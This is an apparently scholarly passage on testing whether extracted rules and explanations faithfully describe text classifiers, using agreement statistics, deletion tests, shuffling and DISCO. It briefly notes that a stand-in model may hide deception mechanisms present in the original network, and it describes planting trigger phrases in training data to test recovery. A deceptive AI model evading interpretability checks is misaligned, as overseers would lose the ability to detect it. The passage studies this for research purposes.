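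### Agreement and accuracy

Agreement, unlike accuracy, doesn't depend on which labels are correct. Rules can be about as accurate as a classifier and still often disagree with it, so a paper that reports only the two accuracies doesn't show how closely the rules match the classifier. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) explains why, using language models and their compressed copies. A model and its copy can both answer 75% of questions correctly even though compression turned 15% of the answers from right to wrong and another 15% from wrong to right.

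They also give the limits. If the accuracies are a and b, the share of texts that both get right, r, is at least a + b − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and b. With two labels, agreement is the share both get right plus the share both get wrong, which comes to 1 − a − b + 2r. For Murdoch and Szlam's network (95.3% accurate on Yelp reviews) and rule list (86.5%), the two extremes look like this:

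| Share of reviews | Errors overlap as much as possible | Errors never overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 86.5% | 81.8% |
| Only the network right | 8.8% | 13.5% |
| Only the rules right | 0% | 4.7% |
| Both wrong | 4.7% | 0% |
| Agreement | 91.2% | 81.8% |

The rules reproduce all of the network's mistakes in the left column and none of them in the right. The two accuracies don't show which column is closer to the truth. To find out, one has to run the rules and the network on the same texts and compare their labels.

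### Correcting for chance

Even a measured agreement can look better than it is. Suppose a spam filter labels 90% of messages as harmless. A rule that labels every message harmless agrees with it 90% of the time without having picked up anything about what the filter responds to. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, subtracts the agreement one would expect if the two sets of labels were unrelated:

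κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

κ is 1 when the two always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. For the spam rule, the agreement expected by chance is 90%, the same as the actual agreement, so κ is 0. Correcting for chance can also reverse a ranking. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares two automatic classifiers of language models' written reasoning. The classifiers agree on 82.3% of one group of cases and 80.8% of another, but κ is lower for the first group (0.35) than for the second (0.42).

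In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret κ as the share of labels one classifier copies from the other, if it picks the rest at random with the same label frequencies. If the Yelp network and rule list each label half the reviews positive, their possible agreement of 81.8% to 91.2% corresponds to a κ of 0.64 to 0.82.

However, two classifiers that are both good at a task will agree on many texts just because both are right. Klein and colleagues therefore study a version of κ that measures whether the two make mistakes on the same items. If the Yelp network and rule list made their mistakes independently, they would both be right on 82.4% of reviews and both wrong on 0.6%, so they would agree on 83.1%. An actual agreement of 83% would therefore not show that the list had captured anything particular to this network. Even the maximum agreement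 of 91.2% would give a κ of only 0.48 on this version. Gao and colleagues address the same problem more directly by checking how many of the classifier's mistakes their rules reproduce.

κ cannot be high when the two label frequencies (in the first version) or the two accuracies (in the second) are far apart. Both versions are also noisy in small samples. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval still spanned about 0.2 with 400 items.

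Rare labels cause similar trouble for other measures. Wood-Doughty and colleagues imitated a network that assigns hospital notes diagnosis and procedure codes from a set of 8,922. For each code, they fitted a bag-of-words model to the network's probabilities. They computed the AUC, the probability that the imitation gives a higher score to a case where the network assigns the code than to one where it doesn't. Pooled over all codes, the AUC was 0.995, but the F-score for the yes-or-no decisions was only 0.416. Averaged over codes, so that rare ones count as much as common ones, the figures were 0.980 and 0.052. Part of the gap may arise because the imitation's scores are not proper probabilities, so the cut-off of 0.5 probably suits them badly. Still, the F-score is the more relevant measure of how well the imitation predicts which codes the network will assign, and it is poor in both cases.

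### Where rival rules give different labels

Suppose that "not" changes the toy classifier's label in 5% of a collection of texts. A bag-of-words model with the same weights for the four sentiment words, and 0 for "not", agrees with the classifier on the other 95%. It misses the reversal entirely. Correcting for chance hardly helps, since κ is 0.90 if both labels are equally common. The failure only becomes obvious when agreement is reported separately for the texts where it could occur. If "not" stands before a sentiment word in 8% of the texts, the results are:

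| Texts | Share of collection | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| No "not" before a sentiment word | 92% | 100% |
| "Not" before a sentiment word | 8% | 37.5% |
| All | 100% | 95% |

Before testing a rule, it helps to list the alternatives and find texts on which they predict different labels. Here the alternatives are a plain bag-of-words model and one extended with modifiers such as "not". Texts on which both predict the same label don't help to choose between them, however many there are. A random sample may contain too few texts on which they differ. If they differ on only one text in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no such text.

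The few texts on which a simple rule fails may also be the ones that justified using a neural network. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) studied networks that predict numbers instead of labels and found that simple imitations could match a network closely yet miss its gains over simpler models. Some imitations predicted the data worse than linear models trained on the data directly. The same can happen with text. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, Murdoch and Szlam's network was 4.7 percentage points more accurate than a bag-of-words classifier whose accuracy they quote. The two could therefore agree on up to 95% of sentences even though the bag-of-words classifier lacks all of the network's extra accuracy.

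### What a finite sample can show

For any finite set of texts, many different functions give the same labels on that set but different labels elsewhere. With two labels and only 20 further texts, there are over a million ways to label those texts, all compatible with perfect agreement on the original set. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) therefore distinguishes agreement on a finite set of points from equality on every input in the domain, which is a far stronger requirement.

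Testing is still useful. If a rule list matches the classifier on all of 1,000 randomly drawn texts that weren't used to build it, we can be 95% confident that the two disagree on fewer than about 0.3% of texts from the same source. This is strong support for a decision claim about that source, but it isn't evidence about texts from elsewhere. It also doesn't show which mechanism the classifier uses, since the classifier with stored phrases and the one that reverses values make the same decision on every possible text. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion formally. If an interpretation only has to match a network component's outputs to within some error, more than one interpretation can qualify, and the component cannot be identified from its interpretation.

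Two models can also give the same labels even when different words matter to their decisions. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, compared eleven language models on yes-or-no questions about short passages. They measured how strongly each model favoured one answer and how much this preference changed when they deleted single words. For the typical pair, one model's preferences accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's. The effects of deleting words from one model's input accounted for only 17% of the variation in the effects on the other.

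Much of the match in preferences comes from both models favoring the right answer, so the contrast is smaller than it looks. When the researchers deleted whole sentences, the figures were 72% and 45% overall, but 50% and 43% among questions whose correct answer was "true", and 41% and 43% among those whose correct answer was "false". No model in this study was trained to imitate another, so these numbers don't apply directly to extracted rules. But a rule list is also a separate model, and its agreement with a network on labels could come mostly from both being right.

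### Simplified transformers on unfamiliar inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a simplified model that matches the original on familiar inputs still matches it on unfamiliar ones. They trained small transformers, simplified part of each one's internal computation, and compared the two versions' predictions.

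Their main task used strings of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested at most ten deep. The model had to predict the correct closing bracket at least ten positions after its opening partner, so it had to find the most recent bracket still open. It did this in its second layer, using attention. Attention compares a query vector for the current position with a key vector for each available position, and gives the most weight to the positions whose keys match best. The researchers simplified this step in three ways:

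- They projected the keys and queries onto the few directions that best summarised them in 1,000 training strings.
- They grouped the keys and queries from those strings into clusters and replaced each vector with the nearest cluster centre.
- They gave all the attention to the single best-matching position. This method, called one-hot attention, uses no training data.

The original model was perfect on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training, nearly perfect on unseen patterns, and right about 75% of the time on strings nested deeper than in training. With only four of 32 directions, the simplified version matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on familiar patterns, but it deviated considerably on unseen patterns, where the original was still nearly perfect. Clustering produced the same kind of gap.

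The errors suggest why. The simplified vectors preserved whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but they did not clearly distinguish exact depths. Knowing whether the depth is odd or even is often enough to find the right bracket in simple strings, but a simplified version with eight directions failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. Anyone who studied only the simplified version would have underestimated what the model could do.

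One-hot attention approximated the original model well on every test set except the deeper strings, where it was slightly more accurate than the original. A simplification can therefore also make a model look more reliable than it is, and someone who used it to look for likely failures would miss some of them.

Friedman and colleagues repeated the test with larger models that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the models on Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep, then simplified one attention head (one of several attention operations in a layer) at a time. On characters that the original model predicted correctly, the simplified model agreed with it more often in Java than in JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest for tasks that need precise lookup, such as repeating a name from earlier in the function, and smaller for spaces and common keywords,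 which depend more on nearby text. Simplifying one particular head reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the unseen languages.

Some unfamiliar test sets produced little or no gap. Java functions with deeper nesting produced none, perhaps because bracket types in real code occur alongside other clues. The third task was translating instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands. It showed no visible gap when a familiar verb appeared in new combinations, and only a small one when the sequences were longer than in training.

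These experiments are a few years old, used small models, and simplified hidden states rather than extracting word rules, so the sizes of the gaps should not be applied to rule lists. But the same experimental design can be used on rule lists, and a likely cause of the gaps applies to them too. Fitting a simplification to data keeps what is common in that data, much as a rule learner keeps the words that most often separate the labels. A rule list taken from restaurant reviews should be compared with the network on other kinds of review before anyone relies on it there. The one-hot result also has a counterpart in word rules. If a network has learned that "not" reverses "good" but has not learned that it reverses "awful", the rule "'not' reverses the next word" handles negation better than the network does and hides the network's mistakes on "not awful".

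The problem has become more pressing because many recent methods study a stand-in for the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, calls it the proxy fidelity problem. The survey discusses stand-ins trained to reconstruct another network's internal activity from features that people can interpret more easily. A stand-in with the right outputs may still contain features and mechanisms that the original lacks, or lack some that the original has. In the survey's example, a search for mechanisms of deception finds none in the stand-in, but the original may still have them. Similarly, a hiring classifier may use the words "he" and "she" even if its rule list never mentions them.

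Barez and colleagues suggest changing corresponding internal variables in the stand-in and the original, then checking whether their outputs change in the same way. They also call for a mathematical limit on how far the two computations can differ at a given quality of reconstruction, but this is still a proposal. A plain rule list has no internal variables to match with the network's, so the first test also requires a hypothesis about where the network computes each part of a rule.

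### Testing a general claim built from single explanations

People also form rules informally, by reading a few attributions and generalising. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, developed a way to check such generalisations. An ExSum rule specifies a group of words and a range in which their attributions should fall. It has three scores:

- Coverage is the share of words in the collection to which the rule applies.
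- Validity is the share of those words whose attributions actually fall in the range.
- Sharpness is the probability that an attribution drawn at random from all words would fall outside the range. A rule with a very wide range is almost always valid, but it has low sharpness because it rules out so little.

Their worked example uses a transformer that classifies film-review sentences. In one positive sentence, "memorable" had a Shapley-value attribution of 0.48, the highest of any word. Zhou and colleagues wrote a rule to express what a reader might conclude from this, that strongly positive words generally count heavily towards "positive". Under the rule, every word that the dataset rates at least as positive as "memorable" has an attribution between 0.48 and 1. The rule covered 1.6% of words and had a sharpness of 99.8%, but its validity was only 3.1%.

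Raising the validity to 90.4% required widening the range to between −0.01 and 1, which lowered the sharpness to 28.6%. A random word's attribution would fall in that range about 71% of the time. The wider range supports only the claim that strongly positive words seldom count noticeably against "positive", which is much weaker than the single example suggested.

Only 64% of words such as "the" and "of" had attributions between −0.05 and 0.05, so the belief that the model ignores them was also poorly supported. Zhou and colleagues eventually wrote nine rules that together covered every word. On sentences not used to write them, the rules were valid 89.4% of the time, compared with roughly 75% for random attributions. Building a set like this took about three hours of manual work.

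ExSum catches hasty generalisations, but it tests them against attributions, not the classifier's labels. If the attributions misrepresent the classifier, a valid and sharp rule will misrepresent it too. In the toy classifier's "not good", for example, "good" has an attribution of 0, and a rule that predicts 0 for "good" in such texts would get a perfect validity score.

### When agreement is enough

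A defender of agreement can reply that many users don't need to know how the network works. A company that wants to estimate how many of next month's reviews its classifier will label negative needs only a rule list that gives the same labels, even if the network works differently. Wood-Doughty and colleagues argue that no after-the-fact explanation can match its model perfectly, so explanations should be judged by whether they are "faithful enough" for a given application. They also point out that one can check whether the imitating model agrees with the network on a text before using it to explain an important prediction about that text.

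This reply is right about forecasting, provided that agreement has been measured on new texts from the same source, and separately for rare labels and known problem cases. Checking agreement on a single text is weaker than it sounds, because the rules and the classifier can reach the same label for different reasons. The check detects when the rules explain a label the classifier didn't assign, but their explanation of the assigned label can still be wrong.

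Wood-Doughty and colleagues go further and suggest that the simple model could replace the network where explainability matters more than accuracy. The simple model should then be judged by its accuracy on the true labels, not its agreement with the network. Their results suggest that the replacement could make predictions worse. The simple model's AUC averaged over codes was 0.901, close to the network's 0.906, but its pooled F-score was 0.326, compared with 0.536 for the network.

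The rules also predict decisions reliably only if nobody rewrites the texts in response to them. If "masterpiece" predicts a positive label only because it usually appears alongside "great", a rule based on it will forecast labels well until someone adds "masterpiece" to a bad review, hoping the classifier will label it positive.

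## What does changing the words of the input show?

Adding "masterpiece" to a bad review tests the rule "masterpiece means positive". The toy classifier's logit would not move, so the rule would fail as a dependence claim. A tester can check other rules the same way, by turning each one into a prediction about an edited text, making the edit and comparing the classifier's outputs. For example, "good means positive" implies that the logit falls when someone deletes "good" and rises when someone adds it. The prediction has to give a direction, because nearly any edit moves a real network's logit a little.

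### Deleting the named words

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two widely used measures of this kind. Let p(x) be the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted label for the full text x, and let r be the words that an explanation names. Both measures follow the probability of that same label after an edit:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

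A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because the classifier loses confidence without the named words. It also has a sufficiency close to zero, because those words alone preserve most of the confidence. The name is confusing, since a lower sufficiency score is better. Suppose the explanation of the toy classifier's label for "great cast, good script" names only "great":

| Text | s | Probability of "positive" | Fall |
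|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 3 | 0.953 | |
| "Great" deleted | 1 | 0.731 | 0.222 (comprehensiveness) |
| Only "great" kept | 2 | 0.881 | 0.072 (sufficiency) |

If the explanation named "good" instead, the two scores would change places, so "great" is the better choice on both measures.

Falls in probability are hard to compare between texts. In "great cast, dull script", deleting "great" lowers the probability from 0.731 to 0.269. This fall of 0.462 is more than twice the fall in the first text, although "great" contributes 2 to the logit in both. The falls differ because the first prediction was more confident, and the curve that turns logits into probabilities is flatter at higher confidence, so measuring falls in the logit instead avoids the problem.

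An attribution method ranks all the words in a text but doesn't determine how many belong in the explanation. DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the resulting drops in the predicted class's probability. If the drops are 0.01, 0.04, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, the average is 0.15, and more than half of the total comes from the largest deletion. Deleting half of a review would probably lower the probability whichever words were removed, so the average means little unless one compares it with the result of deleting words in random order.

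DeYoung and colleagues ran this comparison on classifiers built from BERT, an early transformer, with an LSTM on top. The table shows their results for film reviews, for FEVER (checking a claim against a source text) and for e-SNLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither).

| Dataset and measure | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
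| Film reviews, comprehensiveness | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| Film reviews, sufficiency | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.093 | 0.330 |
| FEVER, comprehensiveness | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| FEVER, sufficiency | 0.122 | 0.136 | 0.014 | 0.122 |
| e-SNLI, comprehensiveness | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |
| e-SNLI, sufficiency | 0.583 | 0.472 | 0.389 | 0.487 |

On FEVER, the words with the most attention were hardly better than random words. On e-SNLI, attention had worse sufficiency than random order. Without the last column, attention's comprehensiveness of 0.105 on e-SNLI would look like modest support. LIME did best in every row, but it had an advantage because its scores also come from deleting words.

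On the film reviews, attention agreed more closely than LIME with the passages that human annotators had marked (area under the precision–recall curve 0.417 versus 0.280). This makes attention the more plausible explanation, although it did worse than LIME in both deletion tests.

The results also depend on what replaces a deleted word. Sun (2026) notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that researchers delete words, mask them with a placeholder or replace them. A replacement may be a fixed reference value, a random draw from other texts or a draw that fits the remaining words. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two kinds of draw agree only when the features are independent, and words in a sentence are not. The choice of replacement can even change the direction of the effect. In the toy classifier's "not good", replacing "good" with a blank raises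 s from −1 to 0. "Awful" and "great" both fit the gap, but "awful" raises s to 2 and "great" lowers it to −2.

### From one text to a rule

A fall on one text is evidence about that text. To test a rule, one has to delete its words from all the texts it covers, or a random sample of them, and also add them to texts that lack them. For "good means positive", the toy classifier gives these results:

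| Edit | s before | s after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete "good" from "good script" | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Delete "good" from "great cast, good script" | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Delete "good" from "good cast, awful script" | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Delete "good" from "not good" | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Add "good cast" to "awful script" | −2 | −1 | +1 |

"Good cast, awful script" counts against the rule's decision claim but supports its dependence claim, since deleting "good" still lowers the logit. Only "not good" contradicts both. The four deletions change the logit by −0.5 on average, but a word with a weak effect everywhere could produce the same average. Reporting how often the logit moves in the predicted direction, along with the exceptions, shows that the rule needs a condition about "not". Tests at this level also need a control, such as the random deletions of equal size that Gao and colleagues used.

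Deletion and insertion can give different verdicts on the same word. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate the two with a pair of probabilities from the theory of causation. They define them for the correct label, but one can substitute the classifier's label:

- The probability of necessity concerns texts that contain the word and have the label. It is the probability that the label changes when another word that fits the context takes the word's place.
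- The probability of sufficiency concerns texts that lack the word and have a different label. It is the probability that putting the word in produces the label.

Necessity and sufficiency are both averages over many texts. In a sentiment task, a director's name should score low on both. In detecting contradictions between sentences, "not" has high necessity but low sufficiency. For example, "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" contradicts "The differential will not grow", and one can't determine their relation without seeing the "not". Yet adding "not" to an arbitrary sentence seldom creates a contradiction. A perfect classifier would therefore depend on "not", and the rule "'not' means contradiction" would pass many deletion tests but still be a poor summary of that classifier.

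The results also depend on the choice of texts. Joshi and colleagues tested whether classifiers follow the rule "if nearly all the words of the second sentence occur in the first, it follows from the first", using pairs for which the rule gives the wrong answer. A classifier built on RoBERTa-large (a later relative of BERT) was right on 93.6% of such pairs from the task's ordinary development data, but on only 56.2% of those from HANS, a set written to defeat the rule. HANS also contains constructions that are rare in the ordinary data, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", so the lower score may reflect unfamiliar grammar as much as reliance on overlap.

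Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) ran a more demanding check in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, using edits to predict errors on other texts. They used three datasets to train six BERT classifiers, three for hate speech and three for abuse in general. In explicitly hateful test sentences such as "I hate women", they scored the word that names the group for necessity and sufficiency. For necessity, they replaced that word, sometimes together with others, and measured how often the prediction changed. For sufficiency, they kept the word, replaced others and measured how often the hateful label remained, relative to a baseline.

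A language model wrote the replacements, which were one to seven tokens long. Balkır and colleagues trained it only on neutral texts, because a model trained on all the data might have continued "Muslims" with something hateful. The classifier would then have correctly labeled the result hateful, and "Muslims" would have looked sufficient for that label only because it influenced the replacement.

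If a group's name is nearly sufficient by itself to produce the label, the classifier should also wrongly flag harmless sentences that mention the group, such as "I live with two Muslims". The table compares sufficiency with the share of neutral or friendly sentences that each classifier flagged.

| Training data and target | "Women": sufficiency | "Women": false alarms | "Muslims": sufficiency | "Muslims": false alarms |
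|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.29 | 2% | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.34 | 2% | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.21 | 2% | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.43 | 31% | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.71 | 36% | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.64 | 42% | 0.88 | 96% |

When sufficiency was at least 0.74, the classifier flagged at least 78% of the harmless sentences. Otherwise, it flagged at most 42%. The test covered only two words and twelve comparisons, but the results support "'Muslims' means hateful" as a claim that five of the six classifiers depend on that word.

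A single importance score would not have shown some of this. The two abuse classifiers trained on the Founta and Davidson data gave "Muslims" nearly the same average Shapley-based attribution, 0.39 and 0.37, yet one raised false alarms on 78% of harmless sentences and the other on 22%. Their sufficiency scores differed much more, at 0.82 and 0.41. Necessity pointed to a different kind of error. The abuse classifier trained on the Founta data had the lowest average necessity for the group names, and it also flagged 37% of sentences that attack objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower."

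### Do the words act separately?

Deleting words one at a time can't show whether the effect of one word depends on another. In Sun's fact-checking example, a name in the claim supports the verdict only because the same name occurs in the evidence. Highlighting each occurrence doesn't show that connection, so some methods score pairs of words instead.

For word rules, the main alternative to an interaction is a bag-of-words model. Four short texts are enough to test it. One compares "not" with "very" before "good", makes the same comparison before "dull" and subtracts:

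D = [s(not good) − s(very good)] − [s(not dull) − s(very dull)]

In the toy classifier "very" has the value 0, which gives these logits:

| | good | dull |
|---|---|---|
| not | −1 | 1 |
| very | 1 | −1 |
| "not" minus "very" | −2 | 2 |

The double difference D is −2 − 2 = −4. In a bag-of-words model, D is always zero, because the weight of "good" cancels in the first bracket and the weight of "dull" cancels in the second, leaving the weight of "not" minus the weight of "very" in both. This holds for any weights, so a non-zero D rules out every bag-of-words model without the need to fit one. Swapping words also keeps the text the same length, whereas deleting a word shortens it, which would itself change the score of a classifier that averages its word weights.

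The calculation needs logits, because converting them to probabilities shrinks some differences more than others. For example, a bag-of-words model with the weights +1 for "good", −1 for "dull", −1 for "not" and 0 for "very" has a double difference of 0 in logits but −0.08 in probabilities. A change of sign, such as "not" lowering the output for "good" and raising it for "dull", is safer evidence, since the larger of two logits always gives the larger probability.

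A non-zero D doesn't show which word is responsible. In a classifier that ignores "not" but doubles the value of any word after "very", D is −2. Repeating the test with "the" in place of "very" gives 0, which shows that "very" is the source. D doesn't reveal the mechanism either, since the classifier with stored phrases also gives −4. A D of zero is weak evidence for fixed weights unless many other words also give zero, because a network may have learned to reverse "awful" but not "good".

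### Shuffling the words

A bag-of-words model gives the same output for every ordering of a text, so around 2020 several groups shuffled the inputs of transformer classifiers to test how closely the classifiers resembled such models. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested classifiers built on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. They selected texts that the classifiers labelled correctly, with equal numbers of each label, and shuffled the words of one sentence in each text. A classifier that could not use shuffled text at all would be right half the time by guessing. The table shows the share of predictions that stayed correct after shuffling, averaged over the three models.

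| Task | Single words shuffled | Chunks of three words shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 50.7% | 56.4% |
| Does the second text follow from the first? (RTE) | 75.7% | 85.2% |
| Is the film-review sentence positive? (SST-2) | 84.0% | 90.6% |
| Does the passage answer the question? (QNLI) | 89.4% | 95.3% |

Pham and colleagues conclude that most of these classifiers behave much like bag-of-words models. For sentiment, the evidence is mixed. A true bag-of-words model would keep 100% of its predictions after shuffling, and the sentiment classifier kept 84%. That figure would be expected if shuffling made the predictions random on 32% of the sentences and did not affect the rest, so word order had some influence on a sizeable minority of sentences.

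Predictions that stay the same after shuffling are also weak evidence that a classifier ignores word order. If "not" occurs in 8% of reviews, shuffling can't change the toy classifier's labels on the other 92%, so the toy classifier would look more like a bag-of-words model than BERT does. A changed label is hard to interpret too, because shuffled sentences are unlike anything the classifier saw in training.

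Pham and colleagues looked for single words that could explain the stability. They took the SST-2 sentences that a RoBERTa classifier labelled correctly in all five shuffles, about 65% of the development set, and found the word with the highest LIME score in each. About 57% of these words were in a dictionary of positive and negative words. When the top word was positive, the sentence was always positive, and when it was negative, the sentence was negative 94.4% of the time. They infer that a single word is enough to predict at least 60% of the labels.

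That figure probably overstates what a reader could do with the text alone. The dictionary words cover only about 37% of the development set (57% of 65%), so the estimate depends on the remaining top words being just as informative. LIME also chose each word because it supported the predicted label, so the choice itself reveals something about that label, as in the importance-based rules of Sushil and colleagues.

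Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024) argue in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?* that word order is often redundant. A reader can unscramble "throws rock the Sam", since rocks don't throw people, but not "beats John Sam". They trained a network to restore the original order, and it succeeded on 94.8% of sentences of the first type and 50.6% of the second. They then tested whether RoBERTa keeps its label for a scrambled input more often when the order is easier to recover. Across seven tasks it did, although the 95% interval for the effect just includes zero (−0.09 to 3.67). On SST-2, the label almost always stayed the same, however hard the sentence was to restore. On BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, whether the label stayed the same depended strongly on how recoverable the order was.

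A stable label therefore has at least two possible explanations: the classifier may not need the order, or it may recover enough of it from the words. *Word Order's Impacts* (2024) lists similar rival explanations from the literature, and shuffling alone isn't enough to tell which is correct. Large language models can cope with shuffled words too, as small, early transformers can. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), large language models had to extract the answers to competition mathematics problems from written reasoning. They were still right 62% to 90% of the time when the words of the reasoning were shuffled, but only 0% to 2.7% of the time when random words replaced them. These models handle word order very well in other settings, so their tolerance of shuffling is little evidence that they can't use it.

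### DISCO: extracting phrases and testing them

Most methods that extract rules test them only after extraction. *DISCO* (Zhang, Setty and colleagues, 2024) makes an edit test part of the extraction. It looks for phrases that push a classifier towards a label, including phrases that should not affect the label. In the paper's example, every book review in the training data is positive and every film review is negative, so a classifier may learn that "this book" means positive and mislabel "this book is badly written".

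DISCO starts by collecting all word sequences that occur often enough in the training data. It then measures how strongly each sequence s goes with a label y among the classifier's own predictions, using normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = log[P(y | s) / P(y)] / (−log P(s, y))

The NPMI score is 0 if the sequence and the label are unrelated and 1 if they only occur together. Suppose a phrase occurs in 2% of reviews, the classifier labels 90% of those negative, and half of all reviews are negative. The score is then log(0.9/0.5) / (−log 0.018), or about 0.15. Even if the classifier labelled every review with the phrase negative, the score would be only 0.18, because most negative reviews lack the phrase.

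A phrase like "masterpiece" could pass this filter just because it appears alongside "great". DISCO therefore inserts each remaining phrase into new contexts from training texts, using only neutral ones, for which the classifier gives the two labels nearly equal probabilities. If the average prediction for the label then exceeds 0.7, the phrase becomes a rule. In the toy classifier, a neutral context has a probability of 0.5. Adding "masterpiece" doesn't change this, so the phrase fails, while adding "good" raises it to 0.731, so that phrase passes.

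Zhang and colleagues applied DISCO to BERT, SBERT (a version of BERT adapted for comparing sentences) and an LSTM. The datasets were full film reviews (Movies), single sentences from film reviews (SST-2), answers to check against a passage (MultiRC) and climate claims to match with relevant documents (CLIMATE-FEVER). In the last two, each rule combines a sequence from the question or claim with one from the document. For BERT, the number of sequences shrank as follows:

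| Dataset | Frequent sequences | After the NPMI filter | Final rules | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | 350 | 228 | 154 | 4.2 |
| SST-2 | 125 | 67 | 17 | 2.2 |
| MultiRC | 547 | 130 | 127 | 7.3 |
| CLIMATE-FEVER | 272 | 79 | 77 | 4.4 |

The insertion test was useful on the sentiment datasets. On SST-2, it rejected 50 of the 67 sequences associated with a label, which shows how often association can mislead. On MultiRC and CLIMATE-FEVER, it rejected only five sequences in total. Either nearly every associated sequence in those datasets influences BERT, or the test was too easy to pass. The procedure doesn't compare the sequences with random phrases of the same length, so we can't rule out that inserting almost any phrase pushes the classifier towards one label.

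The rules for film reviews include "don't even" and "because he's" for negative and, on SST-2, "in its" for positive. Zhang and colleagues regard these as wrong reasons. The test shows only that the phrase changes the output, so calling it a wrong reason is a judgement about the task. "In its" has no bearing on sentiment, but "don't even" often introduces a complaint, so a sensible classifier might give it some weight. When four machine-learning developers judged which rules were wrong reasons, they agreed completely on MultiRC but no better than chance on the LSTM's rules for SST-2, some of which were as short as "n't".

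Zhang and colleagues also compared the rules with local explanations. For each text a rule covered, they ranked the words by importance using LIME or ExPred, a method that selects evidence before it predicts. The alignment score is close to 1 when the rule's words rank near the top. The table gives averages for the 15 rules that covered the most texts.

| Dataset | LIME: NPMI filter only | LIME: full DISCO | ExPred: NPMI filter only | ExPred: full DISCO |
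|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | 0.923 | 0.913 | 0.680 | 0.695 |
| SST-2 | 0.836 | 0.839 | 0.779 | 0.824 |
| MultiRC | 0.885 | 0.902 | 0.798 | 0.814 |

Alignment with LIME or ExPred is weak evidence of whether inserting a phrase affects the classifier, and the insertion test is better evidence. In the worked example that accompanies the definition of alignment, a rule scores 0.89 although one of its two words is the least important in the text. The scores also lack a random-word baseline. Filtering the candidates with the insertion test barely changed the scores, even on SST-2, where the test removed most of the candidates.

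In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues planted phrases in the training data, for example by putting "one two three four" in front of texts with a particular label. When they planted a phrase in 80% of texts and 90% of those shared a label, DISCO recovered the planted phrases on every dataset except SST-2. It may have failed there because the classifier had not learned the phrases.

The rules don't show which part of a phrase affects the prediction. On Movies, DISCO considered only sequences of at least four tokens, and the average rule was barely longer than that. "Don't even" probably qualified because the tokeniser splits "don't" into three pieces. The method could not have returned "don't" by itself, so we don't know whether "even" adds anything. Testing "don't" alone in the same contexts, or calculating a double difference, would show whether it does.

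Zhang and colleagues also write that the classifiers rely on such phrases and overlook the broader context. A test in neutral contexts can't show this, because it excludes texts whose other words favor a different label. In the toy classifier, "good" passes the test, but "awful" still outweighs it in "good cast, awful script". To find out whether "don't even" overrides other evidence, one would have to insert it into clearly positive reviews. Inserting the phrases also produces strange texts, such as "i was supposed to be when or how this movie will be released", and the classifier's response to them may not carry over to real reviews.

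## When do deletion tests mislead, and can they be repaired?

A deletion test can miss a word that a classifier uses if another word in the text provides the same evidence, because the output may not change when only one of them is removed. It can also make a word seem more important than it is, because the classifier may be reacting to the gap left by the deletion rather than to the missing evidence. Researchers have proposed repairs for both problems, but many of the repairs change the classifier or narrow the claim that the test can support.

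### When one word can stand in for another

Suppose a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 if a text contains "great" or "superb", and 0.05 otherwise. A second classifier gives 0.95 only if the text contains both words. For "great cast, superb script", both output 0.95, but the same explanations get very different scores:

| Words named | Either word is enough: comprehensiveness | Either word is enough: sufficiency | Both words needed: comprehensiveness | Both words needed: sufficiency |
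|---|---|---|---|---|
| "great" | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| "great" and "superb" | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

When either "great" or "superb" is enough for the prediction, the explanation "great" has perfect sufficiency but the worst possible comprehensiveness, because "superb" keeps the probability up after "great" is deleted. When the prediction requires both words, the scores are reversed, because "great" is necessary but not enough on its own. The scores are correct in both cases, since sufficiency measures whether the explanation is enough for the prediction and comprehensiveness measures whether the prediction depends on it.

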